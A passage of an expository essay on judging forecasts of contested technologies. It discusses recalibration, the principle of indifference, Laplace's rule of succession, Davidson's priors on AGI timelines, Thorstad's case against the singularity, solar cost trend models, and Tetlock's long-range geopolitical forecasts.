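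Trusting forecasters less moves the two sides' probabilities closer together. By Alexander's figure, people who claimed a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong were wrong 5% of the time, so their odds should have been 19 to 1 instead of a million to 1. For questions with two answers, this gives a k of about 0.21. If forecasters of technology were equally overconfident and the base rate were 10%, the dismisser's 0.01% would rise to 2.4% and the enthusiast's 95% would fall to 25%. Anyone who cites those experiments to show that the dismisser's probability is too low by a factor of hundreds must also accept that the enthusiast's should fall below even odds.

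Recalibration and the model-error formula often correct for the same weakness. Someone who has already raised a probability of 0.01% because the argument might be unsound shouldn't raise it again because the forecaster is overconfident, unless the second doubt concerns something the first left out. The value of k should also come from the record of comparable forecasters. Weather forecasters, for example, shouldn't share a k with technologists who get no feedback or with students guessing about causes of death.

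Kahn and Wiener's list provides a measured example of how much to discount enthusiasts' probabilities. A listener in 1967 who knew how the list would turn out should have cut their apparent 90% to roughly 45%. The heart specialists' three low forecasts are too few to tell whether to raise or lower dismissers' probabilities.

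## Spreading probability when no model can be trusted

The correction for model error needs a probability to use if the expert's argument is unsound. For a reader with no model of their own, one old proposal is to assign equal probability to possibilities they have no reason to choose between. John Maynard Keynes named this rule the *principle of indifference*, although he criticised it. If a prize is behind one of three doors and nothing you know favours any of them, each door gets a probability of one third.

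With doors, everyone agrees on what to count. With future technologies they don't, and the answer depends on it.

### The cube factory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) illustrates the problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long, and we want to know the chance that a cube's sides are no longer than half a foot. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance is 1/2. The cubes' faces have areas between 0 and 1 square foot, and a cube with half-foot sides has faces of 1/4 square foot, so if all areas are equally likely, the chance is 1/4. If all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8. Someone who knows nothing more about the factory has no reason to prefer any of these answers.

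The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to save the principle by requiring that equivalent versions of a problem get the same answer. This sometimes works. Suppose the cubes' sides are between 3 and 12 inches long, and each doubling in size gets equal probability. Length doubles twice, from 3 to 6 and from 6 to 12, so sides under 6 inches get half the probability. Area doubles four times and volume six, and in both cases half the doublings are below the 6-inch cube, so the answer is always 1/2. But in van Fraassen's factory, the sizes go down to zero. That range contains infinitely many halvings, which can't all get equal probability. Jaynes's method therefore requires a fact about the factory, the size of its smallest cube.

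The same problem has arisen in physics. Suppose each of two particles can be in either of two states, and all possible arrangements are equally likely. If the particles can be told apart, there are four arrangements, and the chance that both are in the first state is 1/4. If swapping them makes no difference, as with photons, there are three arrangements and the chance is 1/3. If they can never share a state, as with electrons, the chance is zero. No known particle follows the first way of counting, although it looks the most natural. Physicists could not have worked out which way of counting applies to which particle without evidence.

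### The same fault in a technology forecast

Suppose we are sure that somebody will build a certain machine within a hundred years, but we have no idea when. What is the chance that somebody builds it in the next ten?

| What gets equal probability | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Two outcomes, "within ten years" and "later" | 50% |
| Each of the ten decades | 10% |
| Each unit of research, if the annual effort doubles every decade | 0.1% |

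In the last row, research effort doubles every decade. If the first decade's research counts as one unit, the second decade's counts as two, the third's as four, and the tenth's as 512, for a total of 1,023. The first decade therefore gets 1/1,023 of the probability. If effort halved every decade instead, the first decade would get 512/1,023, or about 50%.

All three divisions are reasonable ways to represent ignorance, but their answers differ by a factor of 500. The hundred-year limit was also an assumption. With a limit of a thousand years, dividing the probability equally among decades would give each one 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Terrence Fine's point that people who are truly ignorant about a set of alternatives are also ignorant about its combinations and subdivisions. Someone who concludes from poor forecasting that we should "spread credence widely" therefore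 hasn't yet given a probability for the next decade.

### One scenario in a hundred, or one in two

Both sides of the dispute about AI have used the principle, usually without naming it. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in 2023 that existential risk from AI is a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. One of the arguments he thought Cowen might have in mind was that there are many possible futures, say a hundred, and human extinction is only one of them, so its chance is 1%. (Cowen gave neither a list nor a number, so this is Alexander's reconstruction.)

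To show what is wrong with spreading probability evenly over every possibility, Alexander imagines that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. The aliens may want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium or convert us to their religion. They may be heading for Venus, or they may have died long ago. Anyone can list dozens of other possibilities, and the aliens kill everyone in only one of them. This method puts the danger at about 1%, and a more inventive person could get it below 0.5% by adding harmless possibilities to the list.

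A pessimist could use the same trick in reverse, listing 900 ways for the aliens to kill everyone alongside 100 harmless scenarios, and get a 90% chance of extinction. Alexander explains that the items on such lists are neither equally specific nor equally likely. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more possibilities than a story in which their religion requires them to hand out gingerbread every 555 galactic years. The example refutes the counting argument, but it doesn't show that the danger is large. The ship would alarm most people because they know its builders can cross interstellar space and we can't.

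Alexander ends with his own rule that someone totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it 50%, and that anyone who gives another number needs a specific case for it. This is defensible for a nonsense question, because if you don't know what "greeblic" means, it might as well mean the opposite. You therefore have no more reason to expect a yes than a no.

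But 50% is the principle of indifference with two possibilities instead of a hundred, and the starship is a problem for it too. Giving 50% each to "the aliens will kill everyone", "the aliens will ignore the Earth" and "the ship is empty" makes a total of 150%. Alexander could answer that we aren't totally uncertain about these statements, because we know that they exclude one another. He would be right, but his rule would then apply to very few statements, because anyone who understands a statement about the future knows some of the alternatives to it. Uncertainty alone can't justify giving 50% to "Human-level AI will arrive in the 2030s", since the same reasoning would give 50% each to the 2040s and the 2050s.

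Alexander doesn't use the rule for real questions either. He gives a drug with no evidence behind it a low chance of curing cancer, because most things don't cure cancer, and he puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%. The rule is best read as requiring people to give reasons for their estimates, whether they say 1% or 50%.

### Laplace's rule of succession

People who disagree about a contested technology usually accept the same piece of evidence, that people have tried to build it for some number of years without success. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to turn such a record into a probability. He asked how confident someone should be that the Sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far.

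We can apply Laplace's rule of succession to a technology by treating each year as a trial that succeeds or fails, with the same unknown chance of success, p, every year. Laplace would treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The usual derivation needs calculus, but *An elegant proof of Laplace's rule of succession* (Neyman, 2020) avoids it by treating p as one more random number.

1. For each year, draw a random number between 0 and 1. The year is a success if its number is below p, which happens with probability p, as it should.
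2. After n years we have n + 1 random numbers, one for each year and p itself. All n years are failures exactly when p is the smallest.
3. Each of the n + 1 numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1).
4. By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1).
5. Given that the first n years failed, the chance that the next m also fail is the second figure divided by the first:

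(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

The field of AI was founded in 1956, and in the 70 years since, no one has built a machine that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. The chance of no success in the next ten years is 71/81, or about 88%, which leaves about 12% for success. A longer run of failures lowers the chance of success, but only gradually. For a technology pursued for only 20 years, the chance of ten more years of failure is 21/31, which leaves about 32% for success.

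An argument from false alarms can claim more confidence than the record supports. In a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant noted that AI researchers had a very long history of extravagant promises and failure, and concluded with 99.999% confidence that AI would not suddenly become superintelligent. Another replied that the record was far too short for that. If you flip an unfamiliar coin 20 times and never see heads, you can conclude that the chance of heads is something like 1 in 20, but not 1 in 100,000. The second participant then counted each decade since 1950 as one failed trial. With six failures, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 8 chance of success in the next decade. It would take about 100,000 failures to lower that chance to 1 in 100,000, the level implied by 99.999% confidence.

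The reply is correct that six failed decades, without other evidence, don't justify near-certainty. But the failures alone don't establish the 1 in 8 either, because Laplace's starting assumption guarantees a positive probability after any number of them. Inventors have been trying to build perpetual motion machines for at least 800 years, and the rule still gives them a 1.2% chance of success in the next ten years, although physics gives a much better answer. The rule also implies that every technology arrives eventually if people keep trying, since the probability of m further failures approaches zero as m grows. J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative in 1932 that leaves some probability for "never".

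### Where the rule goes wrong

Laplace's rule is most obviously too optimistic before anyone has tried, when it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within the first ten. By this rule, we should expect about nine in ten new fields with ambitious goals to achieve them within a decade, which is absurd. The rule is still too optimistic after a few decades of failure.

The length of a trial also changes the answer. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One counts the decade as a single failed trial and gets a 2/3 chance of no earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten failed years and gets 11/21, or about 52%. They disagree because, before seeing any data, the first assumed a 1/2 chance of a quiet decade and the second assumed 1/11.

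The chance of success in a year and the chance in a decade are related like the side and the volume of a cube in the cube factory example, so a person who treats all values of one as equally likely can't do the same for the other. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* adds that a uniform spread isn't even a natural starting point. The essay points out that such a spread makes a chance between 0 and 0.0001 exactly as likely as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes succeed only in rare cases and there is seldom any reason for one to fall in the second range.

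Sevilla and Erdil make the result independent of trial length by letting the trials become infinitely short. After T years without success, the chance of success in the next t years is then t/(T + t), whether one measures in days or decades. For the next ten years, this gives 12.5% in the 70-year case and 33% in the 20-year case, close to the earlier answers, but it still gives 91% for a project one year old. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula does poorly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

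### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) tried to repair Laplace's rule by adding a little common knowledge about research. He asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort was going into AI each year and that nobody had yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as a program or programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. The plain version of Laplace's rule, applied at the end of 2020, gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

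His main change is to replace the 50% chance of success in the first year with something lower, 1/N. If we otherwise keep Laplace's method, then after n failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within the next m years is

m/(N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's preferred value is 300, which implies that AGI had an even chance of arriving within the first 299 years. After 64 years without AGI, the formula gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2%, that it arrives in the next 16.

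He chose 300 by looking at several reference classes. He considers ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build the most relevant class. He lists 11 that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years, but he discounts them because a list of successes leaves out the failures. From this class he gets a first-year chance of 1/50 or 1/300, depending on the size of the discount, and he thinks anything below 1/3,000 is hard to defend. Well-known mathematical conjectures had a chance of about 1/170 of being solved in a given year, though he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

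Another reference class guards against the absurd result of nine finished projects. Davidson supposes that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten technologies that would transform society, and he expects fewer than one to arrive every twenty years. He therefore limits the first-year chance to below 1/100. This check is useful when assigning sizeable probabilities to contested futures one at a time, because together the probabilities imply how many of those futures to expect.

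The start date matters too, since it determines the number of failures. One could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since society began, so the count should start in 5000 BC. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, if each calendar year is one trial.

| Effort began in | First-year chance 1/100 | First-year chance 1/300 | First-year chance 1/1,000 |
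|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable around 2000, and philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols around 1650. Moving the start date between 1956 and 2000 changes little, especially when the first-year chance is low, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from a few decades of failure. Moving it to 5000 BC makes AGI look very unlikely, but Davidson objects that a year in the Bronze Age offered less opportunity to build AGI than a year in the twentieth century. When he weights each year by the technological progress made in it, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as 139 trials, and the 0.22% in the first column rises to 5%.

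The definition of a trial makes more difference. With calendar years as trials, Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4%. If a trial is a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, the estimate rises to 8%, because AI research has been growing faster than research in general. If a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system, the estimate is 15%, though part of that increase comes from giving more weight to a late start date. Davidson combined these methods, with a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

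He stresses that the inputs are highly subjective. But on this method, the decades of failure alone couldn't justify a probability of AGI by 2036 well below 5%. Anyone with a probability that low would need to have believed from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the report, calls the method useless because a "first trial" of AGI isn't defined clearly enough to have a sensible probability. Davidson agrees that research isn't a series of independent trials. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the annual chances of AGI in these models were within a factor of two of his own. The results therefore depend more on the first-year chance than on treating research as a series of trials, but the first-year chance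 is still a matter of judgement.

A more serious limitation is that the method deliberately ignores how good AI has become. If someone had kept applying the calendar-year version since Davidson published it, by the end of 2026 there would be 70 failures and ten years left, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would have fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%. Over the same period, many forecasters moved their dates much earlier because of what they saw the systems do. Davidson meant his 8% only as a starting point for someone who had not yet looked at that evidence.

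### Extraordinary claims

David Thorstad defends a different default. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, considers the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice. He calls this an extraordinary claim, by which he means one with a low prior probability, and says that it needs extraordinary evidence. It isn't enough that such growth is physically possible, that nothing rules it out, or that a few considerations suggest it. Until its advocates produce many excellent reasons, he thinks "it is appropriate to place low credence in the singularity hypothesis". (Thorstad's 2022 working paper of the same title had "very low credence".)

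This fits Bayes' rule, under which a claim with a lower prior probability needs stronger evidence to reach the same final probability. Thorstad's argument therefore depends on why the claim should have a low prior. His main reason is that very fast growth rarely lasts. A well-known 1960 model of world population fitted the past closely and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, but growth slowed long before that.

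Thorstad applies this standard to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent machines would be proportionately better at designing their successors. Chalmers pointed to the large difference between what Alan Turing could design and what an average person could. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Ideas often get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one.

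Thorstad addresses a narrower claim than Davidson does. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and doubts only the explosive growth afterwards. Someone could accept his low starting probability for that growth and still give AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036. Citing his burden of proof against every contested claim about AI would be a mistake, because the less specific claims don't depend on hyperfast growth.

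Even the growth claim looks more or less extraordinary depending on the reference class. Growth through many orders of magnitude is very unusual among populations but not among computer components. Thorstad himself reports that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. He answers that computing power is the wrong quantity to look at, because exponential increases in it have led to roughly linear gains at chess, Go and weather prediction. This argument about which class fits supports his conclusion better than calling the claim "extraordinary" does.

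On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points out that nobody has a base rate for alien starships destroying the Earth, because none has ever come. For AI, one person can argue that the base rate is about 0%, because there have been a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none killed everybody. Another can argue that it is about 100%, because more intelligent species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times in human evolution and wiped them out each time. Alexander calls this "reference class tennis", a term from the LessWrong community.

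Laplace's rule gives 1 in 102 for the next invention and 13 in 14 for the next successor, but it doesn't determine which class applies. Neither class is very good. The inventions were nearly all tools that did nothing without people, and it is far from clear that the later human species killed off the earlier ones, some of which may have evolved into them.

In similar exchanges on LessWrong, one side put the singularity in the class of grand promises about the future, which had almost never come true. The other put it in the class of inventions that changed the human condition, such as agriculture, factories and computers, and added that people who predicted that things would stay the same had always been wrong. A sceptic answered that denying one particular change is not the same as predicting no change at all. The sceptic was right. Some large change will almost certainly come, but this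 doesn't tell us which one, so a list of past revolutions isn't enough by itself to justify assigning much probability to the next one proposed.

Putting a number on "extraordinary" can make the dispute more manageable. Davidson does this for the objection that AGI would change the world too much to be realistic. He assumes that history contains only two developments with a comparable effect on work and society, and weights past years by how much technological progress they brought. This gives an upper limit of about 1/130 on the first-year chance of AGI. As of the end of 2020, that limit allowed a chance of up to about 8% by 2036, assuming a 1956 start. The rarity of such transformations was therefore a good reason to reject Laplace's 20%, but going as low as one in a million would have required a further argument about AI itself.

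## How an unreliable forecast can still carry information

Spreading credence evenly is one response to poor forecasting, and planning without forecasts is another. In *Nanotechnology and Societal Transformation*, a paper for a US government workshop in 2000, Crow and Sarewitz criticised the belief that nobody can prepare for science and technology because nobody can predict them, arguing that preparation "obviously does not require accurate prediction".

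Bostrom answers that the alternatives to forecasting also depend on prediction. Learning from experience helps only if its lessons will still apply, and watching the present helps only if it reveals lasting trends or other clues to the future. Anyone building a resilient institution has to predict which kind will prove resilient. He adds in a footnote that we lift a glass because we predict that drinking will quench our thirst. This is true, but it doesn't show that planners need forecasts of technology, since nobody doubts that we can predict what drinking water will do.

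Crow and Sarewitz's paper supports Bostrom better than the glass example does. They call predicting the impacts of nanotechnology "an impossible task", but then suggest that its first useful products may be sensors. Sensors that could tell who will have a heart attack in middle age might undermine health insurance, which spreads risk among people when nobody knows which of them will fall ill. Crow and Sarewitz describe such ideas as simple extrapolations of current trends, and they want researchers to study past technologies to anticipate how society is likely to change. They reject only accurate prediction and rely on rough predictions themselves, so they disagree with Bostrom less than he suggests.

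Bostrom's main point is that predictability comes in degrees. The future is partly predictable if we can rule out even one scenario, or have grounds to consider one more probable than another. Suppose a city gives each of four energy sources a 25% chance of dominating in 2050. If it can rule out one, the others rise to 33%. If it then learns that one of the three is twice as likely as either of the others, the probabilities become 50%, 25% and 25%. The city still can't say which source will dominate, but it has reason to treat them differently.

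The distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. In Bostrom's example, we can't tell where a traveller will be an hour into a journey, but the traveller will almost certainly have arrived after five hours.

### A forecaster who is wrong more often than right

Of the thousand conceivable inventions in the earlier example, 100 arrive. A forecaster names 100 of the thousand, and 45 of those arrive. We can calculate the likelihood ratio to find out how much we learn when the forecaster names an invention.

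1. Of the 100 inventions that arrive, the forecaster named 45, or 45%.
2. Of the 900 that don't arrive, the forecaster named 55, or 6.1%.
3. The likelihood ratio is 45 divided by 6.1, or about 7.4.
4. Before we see the list, the odds that an invention will arrive are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 7.4 gives about 0.82 to 1, which is a probability of 45%.

The forecaster is wrong about 55 of the 100 named inventions, but being named raises an invention's chance from 10% to 45%, and being left out lowers it to 6%.

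Whether an unreliable forecast carries information depends on the base rate. In each case in the next table, the forecaster names 100 inventions and gets 45 right. Only the total number of inventions that arrive changes.

| Share of all inventions that arrive | Being named multiplies the odds by | Chance if named | Chance if left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 | 45% | 6% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 45% | 23% |
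| 45% | 1.0 | 45% | 45% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 45% | 62% |

If 45% of all inventions arrive, the list carries no information, because an invention has the same chance of arriving whether or not it is on the list. Without knowing the share of all inventions that arrive, nobody can tell which row describes Kahn and Wiener's innovations.

### Correcting a biased forecaster

Carla, from the example of the hundred inventions, had good discrimination but bad calibration. She gave 50% to her twenty picks and 40% to the rest. Anyone who knows her record can recalibrate her forecasts by reading 50% as 80% and 40% as 5%, which makes them the same as Ben's. The correction will work on her next hundred forecasts if she keeps making the same kind of mistake.

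Now suppose Dora gave 70% to every invention. Since only twenty appeared, her Brier score is 0.41. Reading her 70% as 20% improves the score to 0.16, the same as Anna's, but no correction can improve it further, because her forecasts have no discrimination.

A forecaster who is reliably wrong is more useful than Dora. If someone names 100 of the thousand inventions and only two arrive, when a random pick of 100 would have included ten that did, being named cuts an invention's odds of arriving to about a fifth. Under Clarke's First Law, eminent elderly scientists are very probably wrong when they call something impossible. If that were true, their dismissals would be excellent evidence that a technology was coming.

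Real forecasts can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. A reader who noticed this early could have tripled each new forecast and come fairly close.

Cost forecasts for renewable energy have erred in the other direction. *Are we too pessimistic?*, by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, compared more than 150 scenarios from 40 studies published since 2020 with actual costs and found that the projections were generally too high. For large solar plants in the United States, the projected investment cost for 2050 was 30% above what such plants already cost. A review of about twenty older studies had found the same bias. Tripling the solar forecasts, as experience with nuclear power might suggest, would have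 made them much worse. The bias is a reason to lower renewable energy projections instead, but no single factor will correct them all, because the highest for solar and offshore wind are up to four times the lowest.

### Where trends are steady

Forecasters have the most evidence to work with when a technology's cost or performance has changed steadily for years. Farmer and Lafond compare three sources of energy. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Electricity from nuclear power has become two or three times as expensive since the first commercial plants. The cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. They imagine a sceptic asking how anyone knows these trends will continue, and whether coal might become cheap over the next twenty years while solar becomes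 more expensive.

To answer the sceptic, they model cost as a *random walk with drift*. They take the logarithm of the cost, so that equal percentage changes become steps of equal size. If y is the logarithm of the cost in a given year, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly step, and nₜ is a random shock. For solar modules μ is −0.10, a fall of about 10% a year. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so a shock is never undone and its effects add up. The forecast for τ years ahead is today's logarithm plus τ times the drift. If the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K, the variance of the forecast error is

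K² (τ + τ²/m),

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate between now and then. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which grows with every year the forecaster extends it. A longer record shrinks the second term but not the first, so even a perfect knowledge of the trend leaves an error band that widens with time.

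Farmer and Lafond tested this on past data. They had cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, plastics, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that showed significant improvement. For each past year, they used only the six years of costs up to then to forecast up to twenty years ahead, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened.

The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula implies, but they were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to a tendency for one year's shock to carry over into the next. They added a parameter for this tendency to the model and fitted it to the errors. The corrected model fitted well, although beyond about eleven years there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast.

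The corrected formula gives the following prices per watt for solar modules from 2013 onward, in 2013 dollars. The band extends two standard deviations above and below the forecast and should contain the price about 95% of the time.

| Year | Central forecast | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

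The top of the model's forecast range for solar module costs in 2030 is about sixty times the bottom. But the model gives only about a 5% chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The model can also rank two technologies without predicting their exact costs. If a rival cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and its cost had no trend, solar would have an even chance of being cheaper by about 2024.

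According to pv magazine's *Empirical approach shows PV is getting cheaper than all the forecasters expect* (2023), modules cost $0.22 per watt in the summer of 2023. This is below the central forecast, and adjusting for inflation would lower it further. The price is also within the forecast band, but that is a weak test because the band ran from $0.07 to $1.29.

The larger test also has a flaw. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their full records showed no significant improvement. A forecaster partway through those records couldn't have known which ones to drop. The results therefore show how well the method works for technologies that improve over the long run, and it may do worse when nobody knows whether a technology will keep improving. However, some of the 53 trends they kept changed abruptly, so the measured errors already reflect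 some surprises.

### Later tests

Forecasters can instead predict a technology's cost from how much of it people have produced, since manufacturers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that this did only slightly better than extending the cost trend over time. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, so using both adds little to using one.

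*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked expert and model forecasts for six energy technologies, made in various past years, against actual costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs more often. But the experts and all the models underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, although their past forecasts had been less accurate.

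More recent work has extended the approach to national costs and to adoption. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2025) models how far the cost of solar and wind power in each country departs from the global cost, and reports "reasonable predictions with predictable errors". *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) examines the adoption of 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and finds that nearly all followed a similar S-shaped curve, in which adoption grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5% of its final level were typically correct to within a factor of two, even decades ahead.

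In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, the doctoral thesis that includes this study, Wagenvoort (2026) describes how the researchers corrected their model. When they tested it on past data, it was overconfident, especially about how high adoption might go, so they widened its ranges by an amount calculated from those errors. Leaving out any one technology barely changed that amount, so the correction didn't depend on a few odd cases.

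The thesis gives a median forecast of about 80 petawatt-hours of solar energy a year by 2050, with a 90% range of 13 to 470. (The world generated 31 petawatt-hours of electricity from all sources in 2024.) The working paper gives a median of about 85 and a range of 18 to 290. The medians are close, but the upper limits differ by a factor of 1.6, so the width of a forecast's range is itself uncertain.

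All 120 technologies had reached at least 80% of their estimated final level, so the collection favours successes, as Wagenvoort acknowledges. It is unlikely to include technologies that stalled early and disappeared. In *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues also dispute that wind and solar follow the ideal curve. In national data, they find a long erratic phase, then a takeoff and only a brief acceleration. If they are right, a smooth curve fitted to global totals may be a poor guide to growth in any one country.

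### Inventions with no history

All of these methods need data. Farmer and Lafond's test needed six years of costs for each forecast, and an invention that nobody has built has none. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that expert judgement is often the only source of information on an emerging technology. However, where researchers could compare experts with the models, the experts were less accurate.

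One way around unreliable cost forecasts is to ask experts an easier question. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customising, without predicting costs. Researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for older technologies with similar ratings. In a check on wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of the actual costs. The method still assumes that somebody can build the technology and has a design to rate.

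Bostrom recommends studying machines that don't exist yet through what the engineer Eric Drexler calls "theoretical applied science", which uses established physical laws and computer simulations to work out what such machines could do. This method can sometimes show that a machine is possible or impossible. Bostrom also conjectures that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. He admits that this would be false if a possible technology were too difficult to develop however long people tried. Even if the conjecture is true, it gives no dates, so it can support a high probability that people will eventually obtain a capability, but not an estimate of whether they will obtain it in the next decade.

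Many contested futures fall between these cases. There is no historical data on machines more capable than humans, but there is a long record of the price of computing power. A forecaster can use that record to put an error band around the year when a given amount of computing becomes affordable. A forecast of when the machine will arrive needs a wider band, because the price trend doesn't show how much computing the machine would need or whether a lack of computing is what prevents it from being built.

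### What this does to an even spread

Giving every outcome the same probability discards information if a forecast discriminates at all. In the example where 100 of the thousand inventions arrive, someone who ignores the forecaster and gives each invention 10% gets an average Brier score of 0.090. Someone who gives 45% to the named inventions and 6.1% to the rest gets 0.076, a modest improvement from using a forecaster who is usually wrong.

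We rarely know whether a forecaster can tell inventions that will arrive from those that won't. This uncertainty reduces the effect of a forecast without removing it. Suppose the forecaster is equally likely to be as good as the one in the example or to have listed inventions at random. A named invention should then get the average of 45% and 10%, or 27.5%. If the alternative to skill is instead that nothing the forecaster names ever arrives, the average is 22.5%, still more than twice the base rate. To bring it back to 10%, we would have to think this alternative about three and a half times as likely as skill.

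Assigning equal probabilities to the outcomes therefore assumes that no forecast, trend or physical argument favors one over another, or that their effects cancel out. That assumption is false for the price of solar modules, but it may be nearly true for an invention with no history. In that case the probabilities should stay close to equal, though the forecaster must still choose which outcomes to include.

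Giving up an even spread of probability doesn't favour either side in advance, because information can push a contested future below its even share as easily as above it. Physics, for example, pushes perpetual motion below its share. A forecast doesn't have to be narrow to be informative, either. The band for solar modules in 2030 runs from 2 cents to $1.18, but nearly all of the probability is on a fall in price. Cost trends can't show whether people can tell more likely events from less likely ones 25 years ahead. Testing that requires old forecasts that stated probabilities.

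## Long-range forecasts that stated probabilities

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people with an interest in world politics to put probabilities on events up to 25 years away. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024). The questions were about countries rather than inventions, but the record contains numerical probabilities and includes events that didn't happen.

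### Bombs and borders

In one set of questions, Tetlock asked how likely each of 21 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and conduct at least one verifiable test within 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The 1997 group also judged the likelihood of 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock counted people as specialists if they had worked on the subject professionally or, in the 1997 group, had written about it. Across the two years, 15 people were specialists on proliferation, and 9 were specialists on borders. The others were highly educated generalists. Everyone spent only about a minute on each country.

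India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "same for all" column shows the score from giving every case the same probability, equal to the actual frequency, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Questions | Share that happened | Same for all | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
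| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In 25-year forecasts of proliferation, spreading probability evenly over the candidate countries, with the total exactly right, produced twice the specialists' error. In forecasts about borders, specialists did no better than generalists, but both groups were more accurate than the even spread.

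Both groups were well calibrated on proliferation. The specialists' advantage was nearly all in discrimination, which the *area under the curve* measures separately from calibration. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues explain this measure with the example of a government that acts whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reaches 30%. It would catch 82% of the cases in which a country went nuclear and act needlessly in 4% of the cases in which one didn't. Each threshold gives a pair of percentages like this, and together the pairs trace the curve.

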